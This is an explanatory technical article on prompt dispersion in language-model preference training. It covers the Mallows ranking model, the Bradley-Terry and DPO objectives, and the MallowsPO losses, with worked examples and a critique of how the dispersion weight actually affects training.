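# Prompt dispersion: measuring how far people disagree about the best answer to a prompt

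## What prompt dispersion means

Prompt dispersion measures how widely people's preferences spread over the possible answers to one prompt. A prompt is the text a user gives to a language model, and a completion is any answer the model could return. Prompt dispersion is a concept in preference training, the stage of development in which engineers adjust a model towards the completions people prefer.

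Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, explained dispersion with two prompts. One is "1 + 1 = ?", with the completion "2", and the other asks for the best US city to live in, with the completion "New York". Almost everyone will choose "2" over another number, but people will disagree when they compare "New York" with "Chicago". The arithmetic prompt therefore has low dispersion, and the city prompt has high dispersion.

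Chen and colleagues measure how far people disagree by giving each prompt x a dispersion index, φ(x), which is greater than 0 and at most 1. Near 0, people rank the possible completions in almost the same order, as they would for a question with a clear standard answer. At 1, every order is equally likely and any completion seems as good as another. The index comes from the Mallows model, a 1957 probability model of rankings.

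The same paper gives examples from a set of AI assistant conversations that the company Anthropic released. Its high-dispersion list includes requests for cool ocean activities and for advice on becoming a world-famous writer. Its low-dispersion list includes a question about which city the Summer Palace is in and an instruction to capitalise every word of the previous reply. These examples fit the intuition well, but the authors sorted the prompts using an estimate computed from a language model's own uncertainty, without polling people. Some placements look odd. For example, the high-dispersion list includes a question about why cartoon characters have four fingers, which presumably has a factual answer.

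### A property of the prompt and its judges

Dispersion is how much a group of people would disagree when ranking all the completions of a prompt, such as "New York" and "Chicago", so a single completion has no dispersion of its own. The same prompt can have a different dispersion for a different group.

Prompt dispersion can also change with the instructions annotators receive. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The organisers told them to rely on personal opinion, whereas many other projects give annotators a rubric. If the same people used a rubric that rewarded low rent, their answers about the best city would probably converge.

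Some disagreement has nothing to do with preference. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates "noise", which comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, from "signal", which arises when annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Noise occurs even in simple tasks with a right answer, since someone in a large enough pool will get "1 + 1 = ?" wrong. Dispersion is meant to capture the signal, but a raw count of disagreements includes both.

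Prompt dispersion is separate from difficulty. Most people who attempt a long integral may get it wrong, but two judges with the worked solution will agree on which completion is right. Choosing a colour for a bedroom is easy, but people disagree widely about which is best.

The number of valid answers also doesn't determine a prompt's dispersion. There may be a dozen correct routes from a hotel to the station, but most people will rank the short, well-lit one first. People can split evenly over whether to serve tea or coffee, even though that question has only two sensible answers.

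Dispersion is most likely to be confused with variety in a model's output, because a developer can measure that variety directly. If a model replies "New York" every time someone asks about the best city, its output has no variety, but its readers still disagree about the answer. A model might also give three different totals for a long column of figures, even though everyone with a calculator would choose the same one. Chen and colleagues connect the two ideas, writing that in language models dispersion concerns "next-token prediction", meaning the probabilities a model assigns to the next word or piece of a word. That connection is a hypothesis about people, so it needs evidence from people.

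Giving a whole prompt one number also hides differences between pairs of completions. People may split evenly between "New York" and "Chicago", but they will not split evenly between "New York" and a city in France, because the French city does not answer the question. The agreement a researcher observes therefore depends on which two completions people compared, as well as on the prompt.

### What a preference pair records

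In most preference training, a model writes two completions for a prompt and a human labeller picks one. The resulting record contains the prompt $x$, the preferred completion $y_w$ (for "winning") and the rejected completion $y_l$ (for "losing"). It doesn't include how many other people would have made the same choice.

Suppose 99% of people would choose completion A over completion B for one prompt, but only 51% would do so for another. If a single labeller picks A both times, the two records have the same form. If nobody knows beforehand which completion the majority favours, a vote for A is equally likely whether the split is 99–1 or 51–49, so one label gives no information about the size of the majority.

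A second, independent labeller provides some information about how people split between two answers, because two people drawn at random will agree about 98% of the time when the split is 99–1 and about 50% of the time when it is 51–49. With more labellers, the researcher can estimate the split. Pooling single labels across many prompts can also help, but only if similar prompts have similar splits, which the researcher has to assume.

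*Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between pools of annotators, found few preference datasets that keep several people's labels for the same item. PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2, another widely used dataset, gives combined scores for each response without identifying the annotators. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required the fraction of annotators who preferred each completion, but one of its four source datasets had a single labeller for most comparisons. The researchers could keep only the small subset with at least two labels.

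Sometimes the choice is automated. Chen and colleagues had Llama3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, write five completions for each prompt in their experiments on that model. They scored the completions with an automatic rater and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the pair. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) built their pairs the same way in *RainbowPO*, a study that combines parts of several preference-training methods. Such labels come from one fixed scorer, so they can't show disagreement among people.

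### From choices to a training objective

To learn from pairs, a developer needs a rule that links choices to quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). Sports analysts use it to rate players. In language-model training, each completion has a score called its reward, and the chance that a person prefers one completion to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

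$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward of completion $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\succ$ means "is better than" according to the person choosing. The function σ turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Adding ten to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, because only the gaps matter.

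Nobody observes these rewards directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. They minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the dataset, so that the completions labellers chose ($y_w$) tend to score higher than the ones they rejected ($y_l$). Then they train the language model to produce completions with high predicted reward.

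Left unchecked, this second step could carry the language model a long way from where it started. Developers therefore keep a copy from before preference training, the reference model, and charge a penalty for moving away from it. If π is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

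The first term is the average reward of the model's completions. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the two models' probabilities differ. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over completions that the new model writes. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, even when moving further would increase the reward.

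The abstract of *Direct Preference Optimization* calls RLHF "complex and often unstable". In that paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues showed how to train on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

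In words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward completions. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Write $h(x,y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio on the left, which is above 0 when the trained model gives a completion more probability than the reference model does. Solving for the reward then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

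$Z(x)$ would be very hard to compute, because it sums over every possible completion. But it is the same for both completions of a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference between two rewards. That leaves the DPO loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

This formula has no explicit KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the comparison with the reference model now imposes that constraint.

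A larger β lets the model fit a label with less drift. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the implied chance of preferring $y_w$ is 50%. If training then doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$, the implied chance rises to only about 53% with β = 0.1, but to 67% with β = 0.5. Chen and colleagues used both values in their dialogue experiments.

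### The complaint against Bradley-Terry

The DPO loss applies the same function σ with the same β to every pair, whether the pair comes from the arithmetic prompt or the city prompt. Chen and colleagues see this as a weakness of both RLHF and DPO. They say the Bradley-Terry assumption fails to account for "varying degrees of agreement in response to different prompts".

Bradley-Terry can represent a near-even split, so the complaint is too strong when stated that broadly. The reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt, so the gaps between responses can differ from one prompt to the next. A reward model can score "New York" and "Chicago" 0.04 apart, which implies a 51–49 split, and "2" and "3" 4.6 apart, which implies 99–1.

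The complaint is still partly right. The formula has no separate quantity for the prompt that would widen or narrow the gaps between the rewards of all its completions together. And with one label per pair, it may never be clear from the data that a gap should be small, because the loss on a lone pair keeps falling as the gap grows, whether 51% or 99% of people would have agreed with the label. Whether a separate quantity would add anything that the rewards could not already represent is a mathematical question.

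Fang and colleagues point out that Bradley-Terry also can't represent cycles, in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can match all three preferences. This well-known limit has little to do with dispersion, and a dispersion index doesn't remove it, since the index also starts from a single central ordering of the completions.

What Chen and colleagues propose is to split the reward into two factors:

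$$\text{reward(prompt, completion)} = \text{dispersion(prompt)} \times \text{scaled reward(completion} \mid \text{prompt)}$$

The scaled reward comes from a completion's place in the ranking, so neighbouring completions are one step apart for every prompt. The prompt's factor then sets how much agreement a one-step gap implies. In one version of the method, that factor is the dispersion weight, $c(x) = -2\log\phi(x)$. For two completions one step apart, an index $\phi(x)$ of 0.10 gives a weight of about 4.6 and 99% agreement, while an index of 0.98 gives a weight of about 0.04 and 51% agreement.

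An even split can come from general indifference or from polarisation, where groups hold firm, opposite preferences. The prompt's factor is a single number in either case.

### High dispersion means a low weight

The word "dispersion" in the factorisation is easy to misread, because the factor that multiplies the scaled reward is large when people agree, which is when dispersion is low. Chen and colleagues also label $-2\log\phi(x)$ inconsistently, as the prompt's "neg-log dispersion" in their main text and as its "dispersion" in an appendix derivation.

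Related papers make this worse by reusing the symbol. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write φ(x) for the weight itself in their survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, and state that it is close to 0 when dispersion is high. Zhao and colleagues do the same in *RainbowPO*. Three of the *MallowsPO* authors also worked on both papers, so people who knew the original notation changed it. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), which extends the approach to choices among more than two completions, returns to the first convention, with φ(x) as the dispersion parameter and $-\log\phi(x)$ as the quantity to estimate.

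| | "1 + 1 = ?" | Best US city to live in |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people | high | low |
| Dispersion | low | high |
| φ(x) as Chen and colleagues define it | near 0 | near 1 |
| Dispersion weight, −2 log φ(x) | large | near 0 |
| φ(x) as Winata and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use it | large | near 0 |

The practical version of the weight, which Chen and colleagues call the neg-log dispersion estimate, is also higher for prompts on which people agree more. They scale it to average 1 over a dataset, so if the estimate is right, people mostly agree about the best answer to a prompt that scores well above 1.

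## The ranking model behind the measure

The dispersion index φ(x) is a parameter of the Mallows model, which describes whole rankings instead of single choices. Suppose many people each rank the same completions of a prompt from best to worst. The model assumes that their rankings scatter around one shared ordering, the central ranking, and that a ranking becomes less likely the further it lies from that centre:

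$$P(\mu) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(\mu,\mu_0)}}{Z}$$

Here $\mu$ is a ranking, $\mu_0$ is the central ranking and $d$ is the distance between them. $Z$ is the sum of $\phi^{d}$ over every possible ranking, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of distance multiplies a ranking's probability by $\phi$. If $\phi$ is 0.5, a ranking at distance 3 is one eighth as likely as the central ranking, and if $\phi$ is 1, all rankings are equally likely.

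Statisticians often write the numerator as $e^{-\theta d}$, where $\theta = -\log\phi$. Tang (2018), in *Mallows Ranking Models*, calls θ the dispersion parameter, although a larger θ means the rankings are less dispersed. Tang later co-wrote the MallowsPO paper.

### From paired comparisons to distances

Colin Mallows started from paired comparisons in 1957, whereas the modern formula starts from a distance. This origin explains an oddity in MallowsPO, discussed below. *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data* (Marden, 2017) describes the procedure. A judge compares every pair of items independently, with a fixed probability for each pair. If the results form a ranking, the judge reports it. If they contain a cycle, the judge discards all the comparisons and starts again.

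This procedure needs a separate probability for every pair, so ten items need 45. Mallows first reduced this number by taking the probabilities from Bradley-Terry scores. He then simplified the model further by assuming that the items have a known order and that two numbers, θ and φ, determine every probability. Setting θ to 1 gives Mallows' φ model, in which the judge has the same chance of ordering every pair correctly. Setting φ to 1 gives his θ model, in which that chance increases with the number of places between the two items.

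Both models can be written in the form $\phi^d/Z$, each with its own distance. MallowsPO-φ and MallowsPO-θ take their names from these models. Both methods use the dispersion index φ(x), so the Greek letter in each name only identifies the distance.

Tang credits the general formula to Diaconis's *Group Representations in Probability and Statistics* (1988). Diaconis also suggested other distances. The main requirement is that relabelling the items does not change the distance between two rankings. Marden lists several distances that qualify, including the number of items in different places and the smallest number of swaps that turns one ranking into the other. *Beyond Pairwise* uses another distance, the reverse major index, in its version for language models.

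The sources disagree slightly about which distances Mallows originally used in the model. Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, write that he first proposed it with one distance, Kendall's tau. Tang and Marden both trace Spearman's rho to his 1957 paper as well. Their account is more convincing because Marden derives both distances from the same two-parameter formula.

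### Two distances between rankings

Kendall's tau distance is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. Spearman's rho distance is the sum of the squared differences between each item's places in the two rankings.

If the central ranking is A, B, C and another ranking is its reverse, C, B, A, all three pairs are inverted, so the Kendall distance is 3. A and C each move two places and B doesn't move, so the Spearman distance is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. Chen and colleagues give the Spearman distance as 4 in their main text, where the last term of the sum compares place 1 with place 2 instead of place 3. The table in their appendix has the correct value.

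The choice of distance can change which of two rankings counts as closer to the centre. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four items, but in their example the two rankings tie on Kendall's distance and differ only on Spearman's. With five items the order can reverse. Let the central ranking be A, B, C, D, E:

| Ranking | Kendall distance | Spearman distance |
|---|---|---|
| E, A, B, C, D | 4 | 20 |
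| D, B, C, A, E | 5 | 18 |

In the first ranking, E has jumped four places to the top and the others have each slipped by one. This inverts only four pairs, but E's long jump adds a lot to the Spearman distance, which squares the number of places each item moves. In the second, A and D have traded places, which inverts five pairs but moves no item more than three places. A Kendall model with any φ below 1 makes the first ranking more likely, while a Spearman model makes the second more likely.

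The distance that best suits a set of rankings has to be estimated from data. Alimohammadi and Asgari did this with American college sports rankings, using a family of distances that raise each item's displacement to a power α and add the results. A larger α penalises long moves more heavily. Spearman's distance has α = 2, but they estimated an α of about 1.09 for basketball and 0.44 for football, where low-ranked teams beat high-ranked ones more often. Chen and colleagues took their two distances from Mallows and did not test either against people's rankings of completions.

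### Three answers, worked through

Suppose people rank three answers to the question about the best US city: A is New York, B is Chicago and C is Boston. If the central ranking is A, B, C, the six possible rankings have Kendall distances of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so

$$Z = 1 + 2\phi + 2\phi^2 + \phi^3.$$

At φ = 0.5 this is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 2.625. The central ranking has distance 0 and $\phi^0 = 1$, so its probability is 1/2.625, or 0.381. The other probabilities follow in the same way:

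| Ranking | Kendall distance | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.819 | 0.381 | 0.194 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.082 | 0.190 | 0.175 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.082 | 0.190 | 0.175 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.008 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.008 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.142 |

About four in five people give exactly the central ranking at φ = 0.1, but fewer than one in five do at φ = 0.9. The probabilities in the table at φ = 0.9 are close to the even split of 0.167 per ranking that φ = 1 would produce.

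The same probabilities arise if a person builds the ranking in stages, a description Tang takes from work by Michael Fligner and Joseph Verducci. The person picks a favourite, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. At each stage, the chance of picking an item is multiplied by φ for every better item passed over. With φ = 0.5, the chances of picking A, B or C first are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so A comes first with probability 4/7. The person then puts B above C with probability 2/3. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or 0.381, as before.

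### The chance that two answers keep their order

A preference pair records one comparison, so training needs the probability that a person ranks one particular answer above another. For A and B this is the sum over the three rankings in which A comes first, which have distances 0, 1 and 2:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1 + \phi + \phi^2}{1 + 2\phi + 2\phi^2 + \phi^3} = \frac{1}{1+\phi}$$

The last step works because $Z$ factors into $(1+\phi)(1+\phi+\phi^2)$. The result is 0.91 at $\phi = 0.1$, 0.67 at $\phi = 0.5$ and 0.53 at $\phi = 0.9$.

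It also holds for a list of any length, provided A and B are neighbours in the central ranking. Swapping A and B in any ranking that has A above B adds 1 to the distance. The pair A and B becomes inverted, while the number of inverted pairs involving other answers stays the same, because the central ranking places every other answer either above both or below both. Every ranking with A above B therefore has a partner with B above A that is φ times as likely, so the odds are 1 to φ.

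For answers further apart, Chen and colleagues use a formula that goes back to Mallows. If $s$ is the number of steps from the better answer down to the worse one in the central ranking, then under Kendall's distance a person keeps their order with probability

$$g(s) = \frac{s+1}{1-\phi^{\,s+1}} - \frac{s}{1-\phi^{\,s}}.$$

For $s = 1$ this reduces to $1/(1+\phi)$. For A and C, which are two steps apart, the general formula gives 0.76 at $\phi = 0.5$, which matches the sum of the first three rows in the table (0.381 + 0.190 + 0.190).

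For Spearman's distance they use a simpler, logistic formula, so called because it applies the function σ from the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(-2 s \log\phi) = \frac{1}{1+\phi^{2s}}$$

The two formulas give quite different levels of agreement for the same φ:

| Steps apart | Formula | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kendall | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 1 | logistic (Spearman) | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
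| 2 | Kendall | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 2 | logistic (Spearman) | above 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 10 | Kendall | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | logistic (Spearman) | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.89 |

The meaning of a dispersion index therefore depends on the distance used. The two formulas agree at the extremes. As φ approaches 0, both probabilities approach 1 when the first answer is better ($s > 0$) and 0 when it is worse ($s < 0$), however small the gap. At φ = 1, both are 0.5 for every $s$.

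Between these limits, how much people agree depends on the number of answers as well as on φ. Under Kendall's distance with φ = 0.9, people order neighbouring answers almost at random, but they order two answers fifty steps apart as the central ranking does with probability about 0.98. The same φ therefore means that people barely agree when there are three answers, but agree on the order of nearly all pairs except close neighbours when there are several hundred.

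### What φ adds to Bradley-Terry

The tables also help settle whether a dispersion index can represent preferences that Bradley-Terry rewards cannot. An index that uses the logistic formula cannot, because that formula is Bradley-Terry with rewards spaced $-2\log\phi$ apart. φ only makes the reward gaps between neighbouring answers equal and sets their size.

Kendall's formula differs from a Bradley-Terry model. At φ = 0.5, people prefer A to B by odds of 2 to 1, and B to C by the same odds. In a Bradley-Terry model those odds multiply, so people must prefer A to C by 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. The Kendall model gives 0.76, so no set of rewards can reproduce all three of its preference probabilities.

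### Why the logistic formula is inconsistent

Chen and colleagues describe the logistic formula as an "inconsistent" pairwise probability. They mean that it doesn't equal the share of rankings, drawn from the Spearman model, in which the first answer comes out ahead. With three answers and φ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.80 for A over B. The full Spearman model has distances 0, 2, 2, 6, 6 and 8, so

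$$Z = 1 + 2\phi^2 + 2\phi^6 + \phi^8 = 1.535,$$

and the three rankings with A above B have probabilities of 0.651, 0.163 and 0.010. They add up to 0.82.

Marden warns that the probability of preferring one item to another when the pair is compared alone is not the probability that it finishes higher in the ranking. The gap comes from the comparisons discarded in Mallows' original procedure. In this example, the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.80, B to C with probability 0.80, and A to C with probability 0.94. The independent comparisons form a cycle about 7.5% of the time, and the judge discards those results. Half of them had A over B and half had B over A. Removing equal amounts from each side of the 80–20 split raises A's share to 76.2 out of the remaining 92.5, or 82%.

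The logistic formula gives the probability before the judge discards anything, and Kendall's formula gives it afterwards. That is why Chen and colleagues call only Kendall's formula consistent.

The logistic formula understates agreement about neighbours in the central ranking whenever other answers can be ranked between them. If someone's ranking puts two such neighbours $k$ places apart, exchanging them changes the Spearman distance by $2k$, so the odds are 1 to $\phi^{2k}$ in favour of the central order. The formula uses $k = 1$ throughout, so it is exact when there are only two answers. For the middle two of four answers at φ = 0.5, the full model gives a probability of about 0.85 for the central order.

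These differences are small, and an estimated φ could partly compensate for them, since nobody observes the true value. Still, they make the derivation of MallowsPO-θ from the Spearman model looser than that of MallowsPO-φ from the Kendall model.

### Completions nobody has seen

Unlike cities, the possible completions of a prompt are practically unlimited. Chen and colleagues respond that the Mallows model extends to infinitely many items, which they say also makes it possible to interpret unseen completions. Marina Meilă and Le Bao proposed such an extension in 2010, and Tang connects it to later work on infinite permutations. The extension still treats ranking as choosing in stages. The first pick is the best item with probability $1-\phi$, the second best with probability $(1-\phi)\phi$, the third best with probability $(1-\phi)\phi^2$, and so on.

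This extension fails at φ = 1, where the formula would give every item a probability of 0, because it is impossible to choose evenly from an infinite list. Chen and colleagues nevertheless include φ = 1 in the range of their index, to represent a prompt to which any answer is equally good. Even φ = 0.9 means substantial agreement on an infinite list, because 65% of people would choose their favourite from the same ten completions.

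Completions that people never see also affect the probabilities of the ones they compare. Chen and colleagues show this with three completions under Spearman's distance. If A, B and C are next to each other in the central ranking, swapping A and B gives a distance of 2, and so does swapping B and C. If 97 other completions are placed between A and B and stay where they are, swapping B and C still gives a distance of 2, but swapping A and B gives 2 × 98², or 19,208. Under Kendall's distance, it would give 195. How likely people are to reverse A and B therefore depends on how many other completions fall between them, and nobody can count those for a real prompt.

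### One index for the whole list

The model uses the same φ at the top of the ranking as at the bottom. Alimohammadi and Asgari object that under Kendall's distance, swapping the first two results of a web search counts as much as swapping the 91st and 92nd, although users would care far more about the first swap. Spearman's distance has the same property, since either swap counts as 2.

This is a problem for even the simplest example of low dispersion, "1 + 1 = ?". Suppose the completions are "2", "3" and "5". Everyone puts "2" first, but people have no reason to prefer one wrong answer to the other, so half rank "3" second and half rank "5" second. No single φ fits these rankings. A value near 0 would require people to agree on the order of "3" and "5" as well. The best-fitting Kendall model has φ of about 0.26, and in that model only about three quarters of people put "2" first.

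Fligner and Verducci's generalised Mallows model, which Tang also describes, removes this restriction by giving each stage of the choice its own parameter. It could represent near-total agreement about the best answer together with indifference about the rest. However, it requires $n-1$ parameters for $n$ items, while the dispersion index requires one per prompt.

### Fitting the model to rankings

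A statistician with a set of human rankings would estimate φ and the central ranking together, usually by finding the values that make the observed rankings most likely. Tang proved that under Kendall's distance this method overestimates $-\log\phi$ on average, and so overstates agreement, whatever the number of rankings. The error is largest with a single ranking, because the best fit makes that ranking the centre and sets φ to 0, as if everyone in the population would have ranked the answers identically.

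Finding the central ranking is a separate problem. Under Kendall's distance, this is the ordering with the fewest total disagreements with the data. Tang notes that finding it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. For distances that add up item by item, such as Spearman's, Alimohammadi and Asgari find the centre efficiently by matching items to places. However, they have to approximate $Z$, because it lacks the simple closed form it has under Kendall's distance.

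Chen and colleagues treat an answer's position in the central ranking, with the sign reversed, as its reward, so first place has the highest reward. They then use the language model's own probabilities in place of that reward, as DPO does, and never search for the central ranking itself.

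## How dispersion enters the training objective

Chen and colleagues derive the MallowsPO losses in the same steps as the DPO loss, changing only the starting reward and the formula that turns it into choice probabilities.

### From a place in the ranking to a loss

Write $\mu_0(y \mid x)$ for the place of completion $y$ in the central ranking for prompt $x$, where 1 is the best place. The reward is $-\mu_0(y \mid x)$, so first place earns −1, second place earns −2, and each step up the ranking is worth one unit. Putting this reward into the KL-penalised RLHF problem gives an exact solution of the same form as before:

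$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{-\mu_0(y \mid x)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

As in DPO, $h(x,y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio on the left. Now take two completions, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. Let $s$ be the number of steps from $y_w$ down to $y_l$ in the central ranking, and let $\Delta h = h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)$ be the gap between their log-ratios. As before, $Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction, leaving

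$$s = \mu_0(y_l \mid x) - \mu_0(y_w \mid x) = \beta\,\Delta h.$$

The logistic pairwise formula puts the probability of the observed choice at $\sigma(c(x)\,s)$, where $c(x) = -2\log\phi(x)$ is the dispersion weight. Substituting $\beta\,\Delta h$ for $s$ produces the MallowsPO-θ loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\theta} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(c(x)\,\beta\,\Delta h\big)\Big]$$

This is the DPO loss with one extra factor, $c(x)$, inside σ. If $c(x) = 1$ for every prompt, the two losses are identical. $c(x)$ equals 1 when $\phi = e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.61. At that dispersion, 73% of people would put two neighbouring completions in the same order as the central ranking. By this account, DPO assumes the same moderate dispersion for the arithmetic prompt and the city prompt.

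The dispersion index doesn't appear in the exact solution above. A completion one place higher gains the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, however much people agree with the ranking. The index enters only at the last step, which converts places into choice probabilities, and this considerably affects what the loss does.

The substitution also drops the constraint that places in a ranking are whole numbers. $\beta\,\Delta h$ can take any value, such as 0.04 or 3.7, and nothing in the loss pushes it towards a whole number.

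### The Kendall version and its jump at zero

MallowsPO-φ comes from the same derivation, with the Kendall formula in place of the logistic one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\phi} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log g_{\phi(x)}\big(\beta\,\Delta h\big)\Big]$$

Here $g_\phi(s)$ is the Kendall probability for completions $s$ steps apart, and for negative $s$ it is $1 - g_\phi(-s)$. The dispersion index $\phi$ changes both the shape and the steepness of this curve, so no value of $\phi$ makes the loss equal to the DPO loss.

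Mallows' formula was meant for whole numbers of steps, and two different completions are never zero steps apart. Training also applies the formula to values between whole numbers, and the formula has a jump at $s = 0$. As $s$ approaches 0 from above, $g_\phi(s)$ approaches $1/(1-\phi) + 1/\log\phi$, which is 0.56 for φ = 0.5 and 0.68 for φ = 0.1. From below, it approaches 0.44 and 0.32, respectively. The formula is undefined at exactly zero.

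The curve jumps at $\Delta h = 0$, where every pair starts training. No value of $\beta\,\Delta h$ corresponds to a majority inside the jump. With φ = 0.5, for example, the curve jumps from 44% to 56%, so no value corresponds to a 52% majority.

Chen and colleagues propose two ways to smooth the curve. One replaces it with a polynomial, $a_3 s^3 + a_1 s + a_0$, in a window around zero. The window's half-width can be fixed, for example at 0.1, or set for each prompt to $-2\log\phi(x)$.

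The other approximation replaces the whole curve with $\sigma(-s\log\phi)$. This equals the Kendall formula at one step, where both give $1/(1+\phi)$, but is less accurate elsewhere. For example, at two steps with φ = 0.5, it gives 0.80 instead of 0.76. Because $-\log\phi(x)$ is half of $c(x)$, the smoothed MallowsPO-φ loss is the same as the MallowsPO-θ loss with β halved, as the paper acknowledges. Any distinctive effect of the Kendall model therefore has to come from the exact curve or the polynomial version.

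### The claim that contested prompts get less weight

When dispersion is high, $c(x)$ is near 0. Chen and colleagues describe the effect as "reducing the weight on preference pairs", and say that pairs get more weight when dispersion is low. One person's vote for New York over Chicago is poor evidence of what other people would choose, so a developer might want the model to learn less from it than from a vote for "2" over "3".

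A factor that multiplied the whole loss would do exactly this, but $c(x)$ is inside the logarithm and σ, so its effect depends on how far training has gone. The remaining calculations for MallowsPO-θ follow from the published equations but do not appear in the paper.

The quantity to look at is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as $\Delta h$ changes. It sets how hard one labelled pair pushes the model. For MallowsPO-θ its size is

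$$c\,\beta\,\sigma(-c\,\beta\,\Delta h).$$

Raising $c$ strengthens the push through the first $c$, but once the model favours the chosen completion, it also weakens the push through the second, by moving σ closer to 0. The net effect is a stronger push until $c\,\beta\,\Delta h$ reaches about 1.28, where the model's implied chance of the observed choice is 78%, and a weaker push beyond that point.

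The table compares a contested prompt with φ = 0.98, an agreed prompt with φ = 0.1, and DPO, which treats both alike. It gives the size of the push divided by β:

| βΔh so far | Contested, c = 0.04 | DPO, c = 1 | Agreed, c = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.27 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.12 | 0.0005 |

The authors' description is right at the start, when the agreed pair pushes the model 114 times as hard as the contested pair. By the time $\beta\,\Delta h$ reaches 1, the agreed pair has lost almost all of its force and pushes less than it would under DPO, while the contested pair's push has barely changed. When $\beta\,\Delta h$ reaches 2, the contested pair pushes about 40 times as hard as the agreed one.

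If the model currently favours the rejected completion, $\Delta h$ is negative and the threshold does not apply, so a higher weight always strengthens the correction.

### What a fully fitted model learns

With a single label, the gap grows without end under either loss, and $c(x)$ affects only the speed. To find where training ends, suppose instead that many people have labelled the same pair and a share $p$ of them chose completion A. Votes for A widen the gap and votes for B narrow it. The two balance when the model's implied probability equals the actual share:

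$$\sigma(c\,\beta\,\Delta h) = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta\,\Delta h = \frac{1}{c}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For neighbours in the central ranking, the majority is 51% on the contested prompt and 99% on the agreed prompt, so the logarithm on the right is 0.04 and 4.6 respectively. DPO has $c = 1$, so its final values of $\beta\,\Delta h$ are also 0.04 and 4.6. In MallowsPO-θ, the weights are 0.04 and 4.6, so dividing each logarithm by its weight gives a final value of 1 for both prompts.

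The practical difference is large. The table uses β = 0.5, and "shift" means the factor by which training raises the odds of the better answer over the worse one, compared with the reference model:

| | Contested (51%) | Agreed (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO: final βΔh | 0.04 | 4.6 |
| DPO: shift | 1.08 | about 10,000 |
| MallowsPO-θ: final βΔh | 1 | 1 |
| MallowsPO-θ: shift | 7.4 | 7.4 |

So DPO already moves the model little on contested prompts, even without a dispersion index, because the votes for the other completion keep the gap small. The dispersion weight cancels this effect. Once training has converged, MallowsPO-θ has moved the model further than DPO on contested prompts and less far on agreed ones, which is the opposite of what "less weight" suggests.

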